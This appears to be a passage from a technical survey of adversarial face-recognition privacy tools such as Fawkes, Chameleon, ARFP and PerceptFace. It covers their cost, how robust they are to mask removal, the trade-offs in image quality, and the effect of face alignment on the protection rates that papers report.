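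OPOM may not need a server. Using a single ResNet-50 network, Zhong and Deng timed three methods that compute a separate perturbation for each photo. The methods took 1.65 to 3.50 seconds per photo on a graphics processor and 6.69 to 41.20 seconds on an ordinary processor. These times are far below the 105 seconds that Chow and colleagues report for TIP-IM and Fawkes, so the speed advantage of masks depends heavily on which per-photo timings they are compared with. The times also suggest that an ordinary laptop could compute an OPOM mask from ten photos in minutes. FaceCloak needs even fewer passes through the surrogate, but the laptop would also have to store and run the face generator.

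### Networks that protect a photo in one pass

A trained generator creates a perturbation for each photo instead of reusing a stored mask, so it can adapt to features such as lighting or expression. During training, the generator perturbs photos of many people, a surrogate measures the result, and the program adjusts the generator's weights instead of the pixels. Once trained, the generator can protect a new photo without running the surrogate or any backward pass.

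AMT-GAN (2022) and DiffAM (2024) use this approach to apply make-up. They copy the make-up style from a reference photo and make the face resemble a chosen target person. AMT-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. DiffAM uses two diffusion models, one to remove existing make-up and one to add the new make-up. It doesn't run a separate search for each photo, but it still needs several denoising steps per picture.

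Salar and colleagues point out that both methods have to retrain the whole model when the target person changes. Few users could do that themselves. A developer could train the model for one target and give everybody the same copy, but all users' photos would then resemble the same person, which could make them easy to spot. Each user would also have to supply a make-up photo.

The two methods differ greatly in strength. In the results that Yahn and colleagues compiled, AMT-GAN averaged 29.5% over four recognizers and only 4.9% on FaceNet, while DiffAM averaged 75.6%. A single pass through a network therefore does not guarantee useful protection.

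AdvCloak uses a generator to produce a mask specific to each person. Training the generator on many photos of a new user is again the step that takes the most computation, but that person can then reuse the mask.

#### ARFP

*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARFP, a generator that takes a photo and a secret 256-bit key. A small network turns the key into numbers that strengthen or weaken signals in the generator's layers. The perturbation therefore varies with both the key and the photo. The user can later use the key to recover a close approximation of the original photo, but recovery fails if even one bit of the key is wrong.

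The generator hides a second, random 64-bit number in the photo. If the program can no longer read this number correctly, somebody has probably altered the photo. JPEG compression damaged 4.5% of the bits, while pasting in part of another picture damaged 48.3%, close to the 50% that random guessing would give.

Protecting one photo takes about 0.05 seconds, so the album of 500 photos would take about 25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on an RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card, and describe the processor and memory demands as low. The protection rate averaged 95.9% across ten celebrities and eight recognizers. Chow and colleagues report a similar rate for Chameleon, 96.3%, on the same recognizers but with ten other celebrities.

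The cost of ARFP lies in its training, which alternates between two opponents. A restoration network learns to turn protected photos back into clean ones. The program then holds that network fixed and adjusts the generator to make its job harder, minimising

λ₁ · (recovery error with the right key) + λ₂ · (similarity to the owner) + λ₃ · (error in the hidden number) − λ₄ · (the restoration network's error).

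The minus sign rewards the generator when the restoration network fails. A developer does this training, and the user only runs the result. This suits nontechnical users better than a method that must start again for every user or target. But a public app would also give an operator the generator, and Zhang and colleagues assume the operator cannot access its internal parameters.

### When two photos carry the same mask

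The tests described so far mostly compare a masked photo with a clean one. But if people mask everything they post, an operator can find one masked photo by searching with another. Suppose the woman applies her mask to the photos on an account in her own name and to a photo on an anonymous dating profile. If somebody submits the dating photo to a face search, the search compares it with photos from her named account that have the same mask.

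Zhong and Deng tested a mask made with ArcFace as the surrogate. When the gallery photos were clean, the mask prevented a correct match for 76.5% of the probes, averaged over six models. When the gallery photo carried the same mask, the rate fell to 17.5%, because the mask had moved both photos in much the same direction and they stayed close to each other.

Computing several masks for each person helps, but it weakens each mask because the program must keep every mask effective against the clean photos and keep photos with different masks apart.

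| Masks per person | Masked probe, clean gallery | Both masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 17.5% (same mask) |
| 5 | 65.2% | 79.4% (different masks) |
| 10 | 54.4% | 78.0% (different masks) |

Distributing five masks at random over an album would achieve little, because any masked probe would have the same mask as about a fifth of the photos. Using a different mask for each account would make more sense, because photos from the dating profile would never share a mask with those under her real name. Even then, she would lose about 11 points of protection against clean photos.

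Wang and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a single mask. For each small batch of masked photos, Protego calculates the similarity of every pair and arranges the results in a matrix G. It then minimises

(average similarity between masked and clean photos) − log det G.

The determinant, det G, is large when the embeddings point in different directions. For two photos with similarity c, it is 1 − c², which is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 1 when the embeddings are at right angles. The second term therefore pushes the embeddings of the same person's masked photos apart.

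Wang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the K closest search results that showed the person searched for, where K was the number of photos of that person in the database. Without protection, recall was 71.7%. It fell to at most 1.1% when Protego masked only the probes or only the database, and to 18.1% when it masked both. Without the determinant term, masking both raised recall to 78.5%, so the photos were easier to find than with no masks.

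Chameleon and OPOM lack such a term. When Wang and colleagues compressed, blurred or resized the masked photos, Chameleon's recall was between 49% and 63% and OPOM's between 33% and 45%, while Protego's hardly changed. Protego is the best of the three for someone who wants to keep two accounts apart, though at 18% recall, a search still often finds some of the person's photos.

### Estimating and removing a repeated mask

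An operator can also try to remove the mask. This is simplest when the operator has the same photo with and without the mask, perhaps because a friend posted the original. Subtracting one version from the other reveals the mask, apart from small compression and rounding errors, and the operator can then remove it from all the person's other photos. With per-image optimisation, getting the original of one photo would expose only that photo's perturbation.

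Chow and colleagues show how completely someone with the right mask can undo its protection. They present this as a feature, since users can give the mask to a service they trust. For one celebrity, average recognition accuracy across eight models was 6.8% with the mask and 100% after its removal. Removing a different person's mask instead lowered accuracy to 1.1%. They argue that an operator cannot recreate the right mask without the same clean photos and random numbers. But an operator who can learn enough about the mask from the masked photos may not need to recreate it.

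#### The median of several photos

One of the two methods in the 2021 comparison by Rajabi and colleagues adds the same perturbation to everyone's photos. Making it took 13 hours on a desktop computer with a graphics processor, about 12 for the perturbation itself and the rest for training three small networks. They computed it on 200 photos of ten celebrities, then applied it to more than 1,000 photos of 530 celebrities. Clarifai, a commercial service, recognised 87% of the unaltered faces and fewer than 6% of those with a strong perturbation.

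To remove the perturbation, they proceeded as follows:

1. Collect several perturbed photos and take the median colour value at each pixel. The faces differ from photo to photo, so their details largely disappear, while the repeated pattern remains.
2. Invert the resulting picture, so that light areas become dark and dark areas light.
3. Blend the inverted picture with a perturbed photo, giving each roughly half the weight.

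Clarifai's recognition rate rose to about 60% with five photos and about 70% with ten. An operator who had 35 photos and could choose the best blend for each would have reached 80.5%. The blend can make faces recognisable without restoring the original colours.

A fainter mask should be harder to estimate. Suppose the colour value at some point varies by about 40 steps between photos. The average of ten photos would be off by about 13 steps, nearly as much as Chameleon's 16-step limit, but the average of 100 photos would be off by only four. Chameleon users with large albums therefore give an operator the kind of collection it needs. The estimate would still contain a blurred average face, which the operator would have to separate from the mask, and differences in pose would blur the mask itself. Rajabi and colleagues' result shows that reusing a mask is a weakness, but it doesn't show that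 ten photos are enough to remove a faint one.

Their second method avoids repetition. It uses a secret key to pick a few pictures, typically three, from a set of 30, cuts them into blocks, shuffles the blocks and lays the average over the photo:

protected photo = α · original + (1 − α) · average of the shuffled pictures.

Every photo gets a different overlay, so the photos have no common pattern and the median attack does not work on them. The user does not have to store the overlays because the key can regenerate them. The calculation takes very little computing power because it needs no neural network, and shuffling one picture takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Clarifai recognised fewer than 7% of the faces when α was 0.45 or lower and the blocks were small.

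At α = 0.45, other pictures make up 55% of the result, which is an obvious disadvantage. Rajabi and colleagues designed the overlays for cloud storage, where the owner can remove them before viewing. Someone who wants to share a presentable photo needs a much fainter perturbation.

#### Restoration networks

An operator can also train a network to remove perturbations, even ones that differ between photos. Zhang and colleagues tested three such attacks. DiffPure adds noise to a photo and uses a diffusion model to clean it, without having seen any protected photos. CycleGAN learns from one set of protected photos and a separate set of clean ones. BINN, an invertible network, learns from pairs of the same photo with and without protection. An operator with the protection tool can produce such pairs from any photos.

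| Protection remaining after the attack | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

Chameleon kept most of its protection against the general-purpose cleaner but lost it against the two networks trained on protected photos. Chow and colleagues had found that Chameleon resists JPEG compression and simple filters, but these do not learn what the mask looks like, so passing those tests is not evidence that it resists a trained restoration network.

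Fawkes did even worse, although it computes a separate perturbation for every photo. So varying the perturbation between photos is not enough if the perturbations have a recognisable style. Zhang and colleagues tested ARFP with one component left out at a time, and their results support this. When trained without the restoration network, ARFP protected 93.8% of photos before the BINN attack and 24.5% afterwards, about as many as Chameleon. Without the key, 41.2% remained protected after the attack.

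ARFP had an advantage in this comparison because its developers trained it against an attack much like the one in the test. They also ran all the tests themselves, and they do not claim that the key makes restoration impossible. The results favour tools trained to resist removal, but an operator who knows how ARFP works could train a stronger restoration network on photos protected with many different keys.

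## Keeping the photo presentable

Few people will post a photo that gives them blotchy skin or unfamiliar lips. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuraMask* that Fawkes reached nearly a million downloads shortly after its release, yet few people regularly use such tools on the photos they share. The researchers say one reason is that the visible changes conflict with how users want to present themselves. Smaller changes are harder to notice but usually protect less, particularly against recognition models that the protection tool could not run when computing the changes.

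### Why stronger protection is easier to see

A program can strengthen a finished perturbation by multiplying it by a factor α. This takes almost no computing time, but it makes every change to the photo α times as large. Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Face-Off*, give an argument for why it also improves transfer. Suppose the embeddings that a surrogate and a target model compute from the same photo are never more than ω apart. Write r for the amount by which the perturbation increases the photo's distance from its owner's average embedding. Then

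r(target) ≥ r(surrogate) − 4ω.

The factor is four because r is the difference between two distances, and each distance has two ends that can be off by ω. If amplification raises r above 4ω on the surrogate, the photo must also move away from its owner on the target.

Real recognizers do not strictly satisfy the assumption. The two models that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used to check the argument produce embeddings of 128 and 512 numbers, so the distance between an embedding from one model and an embedding from the other is undefined. Amplification still moved photos away from their owners in embedding space on both models. It also worked on commercial services in a test with 30 pairings of six celebrities. The table shows how often the right person was still among the three best matches.

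| Amplification α | Face++ | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 3.4 | 78% | 34% | 75% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| 6.6 | 40% | 12% | 40% |

On Microsoft's service, increasing the amplification from 1.8 to 3.4 provides most of the protection, and further amplification mainly adds visible noise. The other two services require a stronger perturbation throughout. Someone who does not know which service will process a photo therefore has to accept more visible change than some services require.

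### Grain, make-up and altered features

Pixel perturbations look like grain or faint stains, which stand out most on smooth areas such as cheeks, as Yahn and colleagues observe. At Fawkes's aggressive settings, bluish spots and odd indentations can appear, according to earlier work cited by Merino and King, in *Who Wore It Best?*

Image size also affects how visible the changes are. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Oriole*, found Fawkes's changes imperceptible on the small photos that researchers often use. When they ran Fawkes with its standard limit and 1,000 iterations on 54 photos of more than three million pixels each, the changes were obvious. One boy's face had wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots.

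Enlargement is a possible cause. Some tools, including Face-Off and Chameleon, compute a perturbation on a small crop and stretch it to fit the face in the full photo. If the face is 1,120 pixels wide and the crop 112, each altered pixel in the crop becomes a patch of 100 pixels in the photo, so fine grain turns into blotches. Phones take large photos by default, so pixel perturbations probably look worse in an ordinary album than in tests on small crops.

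When the head turns, a flat reusable mask can look like a phantom face on top of the real one, according to Wang and colleagues, who developed Protego. The effect is worst in videos, but it can also spoil a photo taken from the side.

Make-up methods avoid grain by putting the adversarial change into lipstick, eye shadow and skin tone. Yahn and colleagues note that the make-up is often highly visible and may not suit people who do not wear any. Generative methods can also alter the face itself. Adv-CPG, which generates a new portrait, changes the original considerably. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* describes noticeable distortion around the nose in photos from a make-up method called 3DAM-GAN. Such a photo may look wrong to anyone who knows the person, even if a stranger would see no flaw.

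### Four quality scores

Researchers usually measure damage by comparing the protected photo with the original. The simplest common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE ).

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the colour values. If every value changes by eight steps, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64) ≈ 30.1 dB. A higher PSNR means smaller changes, and doubling the change lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

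| Change to every colour value | PSNR |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB |
| 12/255 | 26.5 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB |

Real perturbations with a uniform budget score higher than this because many pixel values change by less than the limit. FaceCloak, the method that makes a mask from a single photo, scored 32.6 dB with a nominal budget of 12/255, which corresponds to a typical change of about six steps.

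PSNR doesn't measure where the changes are or what they look like. Brightening a whole photo by eight steps gives 30.1 dB, and hardly anyone would object. Random noise of plus or minus eight steps gives the same score and can make skin look grainy. Changing 1% of the values by 80 steps also gives 30.1 dB, and in a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels that would be enough for a dark spot 11 pixels wide.

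The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the protected photo, it is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) ].

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, which is high when both get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ ≈ 6.5 and c₂ ≈ 58.5 prevent division by nearly zero. Identical windows score 1.

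An example with invented numbers shows why SSIM is better than PSNR at detecting noise on skin. Suppose the noise typically changes brightness by eight steps and is unrelated to the picture. On a smooth cheek, where brightness typically varies by two steps, SSIM falls to (8 + 58.5) / (4 + 68 + 58.5) ≈ 0.51. In hair, where brightness varies by 40 steps, the same noise lowers SSIM only to about 0.98.

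Two newer scores use neural networks, and lower is better for both. LPIPS, which LowKey uses as its penalty, weights differences at several layers of its network to match people's judgements. It was designed for pictures in general, but *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* points out that human vision seems to process faces in a specialised way. DreamSim compares whole pictures. Its developers trained it on people's choices of which of two pictures was more like a third, so it also responds to layout, pose and content.

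Lagogiannis and colleagues warn that a neural network that scores image quality may rely on some of the same features as a face recognition model, so a perturbation aimed at the recognition model could also distort the quality score. They recommend combining the network's score with a directly calculated one such as SSIM.

### Different scores, different winners

Yahn and colleagues compared FaceCloak with six other methods on 1,000 celebrity portraits, taking the figures for the other six from an earlier paper. The table's last column repeats or adds the average protection rates on four recognizers. SD4Privacy and Adv-Diffusion both use diffusion models to blend the perturbation into the face.

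| Method | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | DreamSim | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 0.92 | 33.2 dB | 0.18 | 0.36 | 46.8% |
| DiffAM | 0.88 | 20.1 dB | 0.14 | 0.41 | 75.6% |
| Adv-CPG | 0.86 | 29.9 dB | 0.44 | 0.48 | 79.3% |
| FaceCloak | 0.81 | 32.6 dB | 0.13 | 0.21 | 82.9% |
| SD4Privacy | 0.81 | 27.0 dB | 0.12 | 0.22 | 68.7% |
| Adv-Diffusion | 0.78 | 28.3 dB | 0.28 | 0.13 | 60.1% |
| CLIP2Protect | 0.60 | 19.3 dB | 0.30 | 0.31 | 61.2% |

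TIP-IM scores best on SSIM and PSNR, SD4Privacy on LPIPS, and Adv-Diffusion on DreamSim. A developer could make any of the three look like the least damaging method by reporting only one score. TIP-IM beats FaceCloak on SSIM, 0.92 to 0.81, but does worse on DreamSim, where lower is better, with 0.36 to FaceCloak's 0.21. We can't tell from these scores alone whether TIP-IM's perturbation disturbs DreamSim's networks more than it disturbs a human viewer, or whether DreamSim detects something that SSIM misses.

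DiffAM adds make-up, which changes the colour of large areas and so lowers PSNR, but it leaves most edges in place, which keeps SSIM high. CLIP2Protect, which searches a face generator's latent space, scores poorly on both measures.

The table also shows that a more damaged photo is not always better protected. CLIP2Protect has the lowest SSIM and PSNR, but four of the other methods protect better. Within a single method, a setting that gives stronger protection makes the photo look worse, but a better method can improve both protection and appearance.

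A score is also less informative if the method was built to optimise it. Chow and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.9493 for Chameleon and 0.8839 for OPOM, the older method that also makes one mask per person. Chameleon's objective penalises SSIM below 0.94, while OPOM has only a pixel budget. Fawkes, which also limits a score based on SSIM, reached 0.9612 in the same comparison, although they conclude that Chameleon gives better image quality than existing methods. TIP-IM scored 0.8850 there, but 0.92 in the table above. Scores for the same method evidently can vary with the photos and settings, so small differences between studies mean little.

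### How much protection a cleaner photo costs

Yahn and colleagues varied FaceCloak's perturbation budget over eight levels and kept the rest of the method fixed. Average protection rose from 67.0% at the lowest level to 85.6% at the highest, but the benefit depended heavily on the target model.

| Target model | Lowest budget | Highest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 74.8% | 94.3% | 19.5 |
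| CosFace | 61.3% | 76.6% | 15.3 |
| SFace | 60.9% | 75.9% | 15.0 |
| MobileNet | 71.8% | 73.6% | 1.8 |
| SENet | 58.0% | 94.4% | 36.4 |
| IR50 | 75.2% | 98.9% | 23.7 |

The extra noise adds almost no protection against a MobileNet recognizer but a great deal against SENet. In another test, masks computed on MobileNet protected close to 70% of photos on five other models while SSIM stayed at 0.95. A fairly faint mask can therefore provide most of FaceCloak's protection.

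The trade-off was much steeper when Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the momentum loop, which gave almost no protection at 8/255. Their test required a photo's similarity to its own original to fall below the match threshold, while FaceCloak's only required someone else to be the closest match among other photos. A faint perturbation can therefore keep the right person from being the closest match in a search and still be far too weak to bring the similarity below the threshold.

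Programs can avoid some visible change by not pushing further than necessary. Many keep lowering the cosine similarity between the protected photo and the original towards −1, although 0 is already well below typical thresholds. Lagogiannis and colleagues instead minimise

|cos( f(x), f(x̂) )| − τ,

where x̂ is the protected photo and τ the model's threshold. The absolute value stops the program from pushing the similarity below 0. Subtracting τ does not affect the gradient, but it makes the result easy to read, since a negative value means that the photo no longer matches. Stopping as soon as the value turns negative would keep the change small, but it would also leave little margin for a different recognizer.

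### Visible cost across demographic groups

Most tests report one average for everyone. Merino and King examined whether Fawkes affects some people's photos differently from others', using 127,320 police photos of Black and white men and women in the United States. They processed each photo at Fawkes's low, middle and high settings, then compared the results with the original using an ArcFace model and a commercial recognizer.

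They measured protection by d′, the drop in the average match score divided by the typical spread of the scores. They measured visible damage with three scores that compare pictures. VIF focuses on detail, DISTS focuses on structure and texture, and PieAPP estimates which picture people would prefer. The table shows results for the high setting with ArcFace, and larger disturbance scores in it mean more damage.

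| Group | Protection (d′) | VIF disturbance | PieAPP disturbance | DISTS disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 2.82 | 0.205 | 0.297 | 0.039 |
| Black men | 3.13 | 0.237 | 0.336 | 0.055 |
| White women | 2.10 | 0.182 | 0.331 | 0.030 |
| White men | 2.78 | 0.227 | 0.344 | 0.042 |

Black men received the most protection at every setting, followed by Black women. The ranking for visible disturbance depends on the metric. VIF and DISTS show the least disturbance for white women and the most for Black men, while PieAPP shows the least for Black women and the most for white men. Merino and King conclude that Black people overall get more protection per unit of disturbance, but Black men get the least when this ratio is calculated from DISTS and the ArcFace results in the table. Merino and King found a significant difference in disturbance between Black and white people as a whole,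 but not between the four groups.

The study gives good reason to test tools on different groups, but it does not show who would object to the changes most. No viewers rated the photos, and the study tested only Fawkes, using frontal portraits with even lighting and a grey background.

Fawkes was much less effective against the commercial recognizer, where the low setting gave especially little protection for the disturbance it added. For Black women, d′ was about four times as high at the high setting (0.67) as at the low one (0.16), while the VIF disturbance only doubled. A user who picks the low setting to keep the photo attractive may therefore get a visible change and hardly any protection.

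### What viewers accept

Asking people directly avoids some of the problems with scores. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of protected photos. For one photo in each pair, the program had limited the largest change to any pixel, and for the other, the overall size of the perturbation. People chose the first kind 468 times out of 1,000 and the second 532 times, so the choice of limit seems to matter little to viewers. In their second study, nearly all the privacy-conscious participants said they were willing to upload perturbed photos. The experience with Fawkes suggests that more people will say they are willing than will regularly use such a tool.

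Lagogiannis and colleagues question whether a perturbation should be invisible. They cite earlier research in which users disliked protected photos even when the changes were imperceptible. Yet many people happily apply visible filters before posting. AuraMask therefore trains networks to imitate popular one-click Instagram filters while also misleading face recognition. Like the generators described earlier, these networks need only one pass per photo.

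They produced 40 such filters and tested them in an online study of 630 people, using a questionnaire designed to measure how acceptable altered photos are. Participants found the filters significantly more acceptable than earlier tools. In tests on open-source recognizers, the filters protected about as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes. Users would probably tolerate a stronger perturbation if it looked like an effect they had chosen, but someone who wants a natural-looking photo still needs a different method.

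### A new face that friends still recognise

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* departs further from perturbations. Its method, PerceptFace, replaces the face with a synthetic one that looks similar to the original to human viewers but has a different identity to face recognition models. Face replacement is an established way to hide bystanders, but the new faces usually look like strangers, so it doesn't suit photos of oneself. PerceptFace relies on friends also recognising someone by hair, clothes, build and setting, and rarely looking closely at details such as the exact shape of the nose.

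PerceptFace also reverses the usual formula, which maximises protection within a limit on visible change. It aims to

maximise S(x̂, x), subject to cos( f(x̂), f(x) ) < τ,

where S measures how similar the new face x̂ looks to the original x. The program works in four steps:

1. It detects and crops the face.
2. One network computes the face's embedding, and another extracts everything else, such as pose, expression and background.
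3. A small network changes the embedding enough to prevent a match.
4. A generator combines the new embedding with the other features, and the program puts the resulting face back into the photo.

During training, a penalty based on LPIPS and on changes to individual parts of the face keeps the altered photo similar to the original. Changes to the mouth and eyes are penalized most because earlier research found that people are particularly sensitive to them. After training, the program needs no separate search for each photo.

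The table compares PerceptFace with Fawkes at its middle setting and with AMT-GAN, the make-up generator. Where two figures appear, each comes from a different collection of photos.

| | Fawkes | AMT-GAN | PerceptFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection on Amazon | 19% and 17% | 25% and 41% | 100% |
| Protection on Face++ | 2% and 3% | 5% and 7% | 99% and 99.5% |
| SSIM | 0.976 and 0.980 | 0.850 and 0.863 | 0.826 and 0.842 |
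| PSNR | 35.8 and 36.8 dB | 20.2 and 21.2 dB | 26.6 and 26.7 dB |
| LPIPS | 0.033 and 0.023 | 0.114 and 0.088 | 0.059 and 0.058 |
| Share of viewers' choices | 27.2% | 4.5% | 64.5% |

Fawkes scores better than PerceptFace on every quality measure, but viewers chose PerceptFace more than twice as often. The 30 viewers gave 600 answers and could also choose none of the photos or one made with either of two older face replacement methods, which nobody picked. They seem to have minded noise more than a slightly different face. However, the faces came from research collections, so the viewers were not judging photos of themselves or their friends. People may be much less forgiving of changes to their own faces.

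A second experiment tested whether people could still recognise the person in an altered photo. Participants saw nine photos and had to pick the three that showed a particular celebrity, one of which PerceptFace had altered. They picked the altered photo in 513 of 564 valid answers, or 91%. The experiment did not measure how often they would have picked the same photo without the alteration. The photos also mostly showed the upper body, so hair and clothing could have helped participants recognise the celebrity.

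PerceptFace is unsuited to selfies and portraits, which many people most want to protect, because the face fills the picture and there are few other visual cues. In some results, it visibly enlarges the nose because the training penalty gives the nose less weight than the eyes or mouth. It also performs worse on real photos, which have higher resolution and less regular poses than the training pictures.

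An operator who collected many pairs of original and altered faces could train a network to reverse the change. Random variation would make this harder, but few other identities look similar enough to any given person. Without that variation, two protected photos of one woman would probably receive similar new identities, because the network that changes the embedding always treats similar inputs similarly. A search with one photo could then find the other, as with a reused mask, even though neither matches her unaltered face.

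## Testing protection on the input a real recognizer sees

Many of the success rates quoted so far, including the averages over four standard recognizers, come from tests that leave out alignment. In these tests, researchers shrink the whole photo, or a detector's box around the face, to the model's input size. A deployed system aligns and crops the face first. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same protected photos with and without alignment. With alignment, one widely used method lost more than half its measured protection, while another more than doubled its score.

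### How published tests prepare the photo

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026. They read the evaluation code where it was available, and otherwise the remaining code or the paper. Only TIP-IM's test detects and aligns the face. The tests of AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and Protego crop the photo to the detector's box. Salar and colleagues released an impersonation script that also crops to the box and a dodging script that uses the whole photo. The tests of six other methods, including DiffAM, DiffProtect and Adv-Diffusion, give the model the whole photo.

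Undocumented choices in a test can change the result considerably. The Adv-CPG and DiffAM papers both report AMT-GAN's success rate on the same photo collection at the same nominal thresholds. On IRSE50, the rate is 77.0% in the Adv-CPG paper and 53.3% in the DiffAM paper. On IR152, it is 35.1% and 12.1%, respectively. Neither paper gives enough detail to explain the differences.

### Why different resampling weakens a perturbation

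Suppose a photo is 256 pixels wide and the model takes an input 112 pixels wide. If the program shrinks the whole photo, each input pixel blends a patch about 2.3 photo pixels wide. If it instead takes an aligned crop about 199 pixels wide and shrinks that, each input pixel blends a patch about 1.8 photo pixels wide. The crop makes the face 1.28 times larger in the model's input, and the patches lie in different places.

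The gradient loop calculates through one particular way of resizing, so it fits the perturbation to one set of patches, and the perturbation can fail on another. In an invented example, a perturbation changes a row of eight pixels by +16, +16, −16, −16, +16, +16, −16 and −16, and the resizing averages them in pairs. The model receives +16, −16, +16 and −16, so the perturbation keeps its full strength. If the pairs start one pixel later, each pair averages +16 with −16, and the perturbation disappears. With the same shift, a coarser pattern of eight pixels at +16 followed by eight at −16 would lose only the pair at the boundary.

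Real perturbations can be almost as fragile. Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the sampling positions by half an input pixel and left the scale and crop unchanged. On IR152, this cut the momentum loop's (MI-FGSM's) protection from 66.0% to 10.5%. SSM-Attack, their own method for distributing the perturbation budget, makes coarser changes and lost at most 3.5 points on any of the four recognizers. When they restricted the momentum loop to patterns that fit a 64-by-64 grid, its average loss fell from 30.0 points to 1.2.

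SSM-Attack is more sensitive to the size of the face. On IR152, it protected 95.3% of photos when the face had the size assumed in the calculation, 71.0% when the size was off by a factor of 1.28, and 52.3% at a factor of 1.47.

To find which part of the preparation weakens the protection, they added one step at a time on 300 photos. The table shows how each step changed the protection rate, in percentage points.

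| Added step | Momentum loop | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling at the new scale and positions | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotating the face upright | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Finding the landmarks on the protected photo | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Applying the steps in a different order would give somewhat different numbers, but resampling clearly has the largest effect. Cropping reduces protection only slightly, even though it discards 39% of the photo. The last step increases protection because the perturbation shifts the detector's landmarks by about 2.6 pixels, so the recognizer works on a slightly misaligned face.

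### The same files with and without alignment

In the main test, Parlayıcı and colleagues used 1,000 portraits and four standard recognizers, excluding the recognizer being tested when computing the perturbations. A photo counted as protected if it no longer matched its own original. They set a separate match threshold for each recognizer and each way of preparing the photo, at a false-accept rate of 1%. They then scored the same files on three newer recognizers that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

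| Method | Recognizers | Whole photo | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum loop | four standard | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| SSM-Attack | four standard | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Momentum loop | three newer | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| SSM-Attack | three newer | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| TIP-IM (300 photos) | four standard | 17.8% | 42.9% |

TIP-IM does better with alignment because it computes its perturbation on the aligned crop and then pastes it back into the photo. Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted this gain before running the test, and it appeared on all four recognizers. In the whole-photo test, TIP-IM came last of four gradient methods by 42 points. With alignment, it beat the momentum loop despite a smaller budget (12/255 against 16/255). The usual test can therefore rank methods in the wrong order. The version of TIP-IM that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested differs from the original in several settings,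 so its absolute rates are weak evidence of how the published tool performs.

Protection rates vary a good deal among the newer recognizers. With alignment, SSM-Attack protected 73.1% of photos against a small MobileFaceNet-type network but only 20.5% against a large one trained on the Glint360K collection.

The size of the loss also depends on how the colour values are scaled. In the main test, the FaceNet surrogate received values scaled for a different kind of network. With the proper scaling, on 300 photos, the momentum loop's protection fell from 60.2% to 38.3%. This 36% loss is smaller than the 56% in the main test, but still large.

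The momentum loop lost 53.4 points on IR152 in the main test but only 2.7 on FaceNet. FaceNet takes a larger input than the other three models, so even the whole-photo test samples the picture differently for FaceNet than for its surrogates. When Parlayıcı and colleagues forced FaceNet's input onto the 112-pixel grid, the loss from alignment grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between models is therefore due only to a shared input size.

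#### Three checks on the result

A difference between two success rates depends on how many photos lie near the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also measured

Δcos = cos(whole photo) − cos(aligned face),

where each cosine compares the protected photo with its original. A negative value means that the photo stays more similar to its owner when the system aligns the face. No threshold appears in the formula.

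| Budget | Protection, whole photo | Change with alignment | Δcos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

The similarity changes by nearly the same amount at every budget, while the loss in points varies by a factor of eight. Measured by the change in similarity, alignment affected the newer recognizers 2.2 times as much as the standard ones for the momentum loop and 10.7 times as much for SSM-Attack.

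The second check compared each protected photo with other photos of the same person, as in a real gallery, instead of with its own original. It covered 142 celebrities, and a photo counted as protected only if it matched none of up to nine other photos. The share of photos protected fell from 92.1% to 64.6% for the momentum loop and from 100% to 96.0% for SSM-Attack. The check did not test a search through a gallery of many people.

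Finally, the researchers replaced their own alignment code with the complete software of InsightFace, a widely used face recognition library. On one newer recognizer, the momentum loop's protection fell from 41.3% to 3.7%. On the MobileFaceNet model, protection was 74.7% for the whole photo, 20.0% with alignment and 10.0% with a crop to the detector's box. The researchers had expected the result for the box to fall between the other two.

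### Calculating through the alignment step

A program can avoid most of this loss by including alignment in the gradient loop. Parlayıcı and colleagues changed only the part that prepares the photo for the surrogate:

1. Take the five landmarks from a detector and move each one randomly by about 1.5 pixels, because detectors disagree slightly.
2. Align and crop the face with these landmarks.
3. Run the surrogates on this crop in about half of the rounds and on the whole photo in the others.
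4. Run the backward pass through the crop to the pixels of the full photo, and continue as usual.

| Method | Recognizers | Aligned face, original loop | Aligned face, new loop | Whole photo, new loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum loop | four standard | 24.4% | 74.6% | 68.2% |
| SSM-Attack | four standard | 86.0% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| Momentum loop | three newer | 1.9% | 47.3% | 56.8% |
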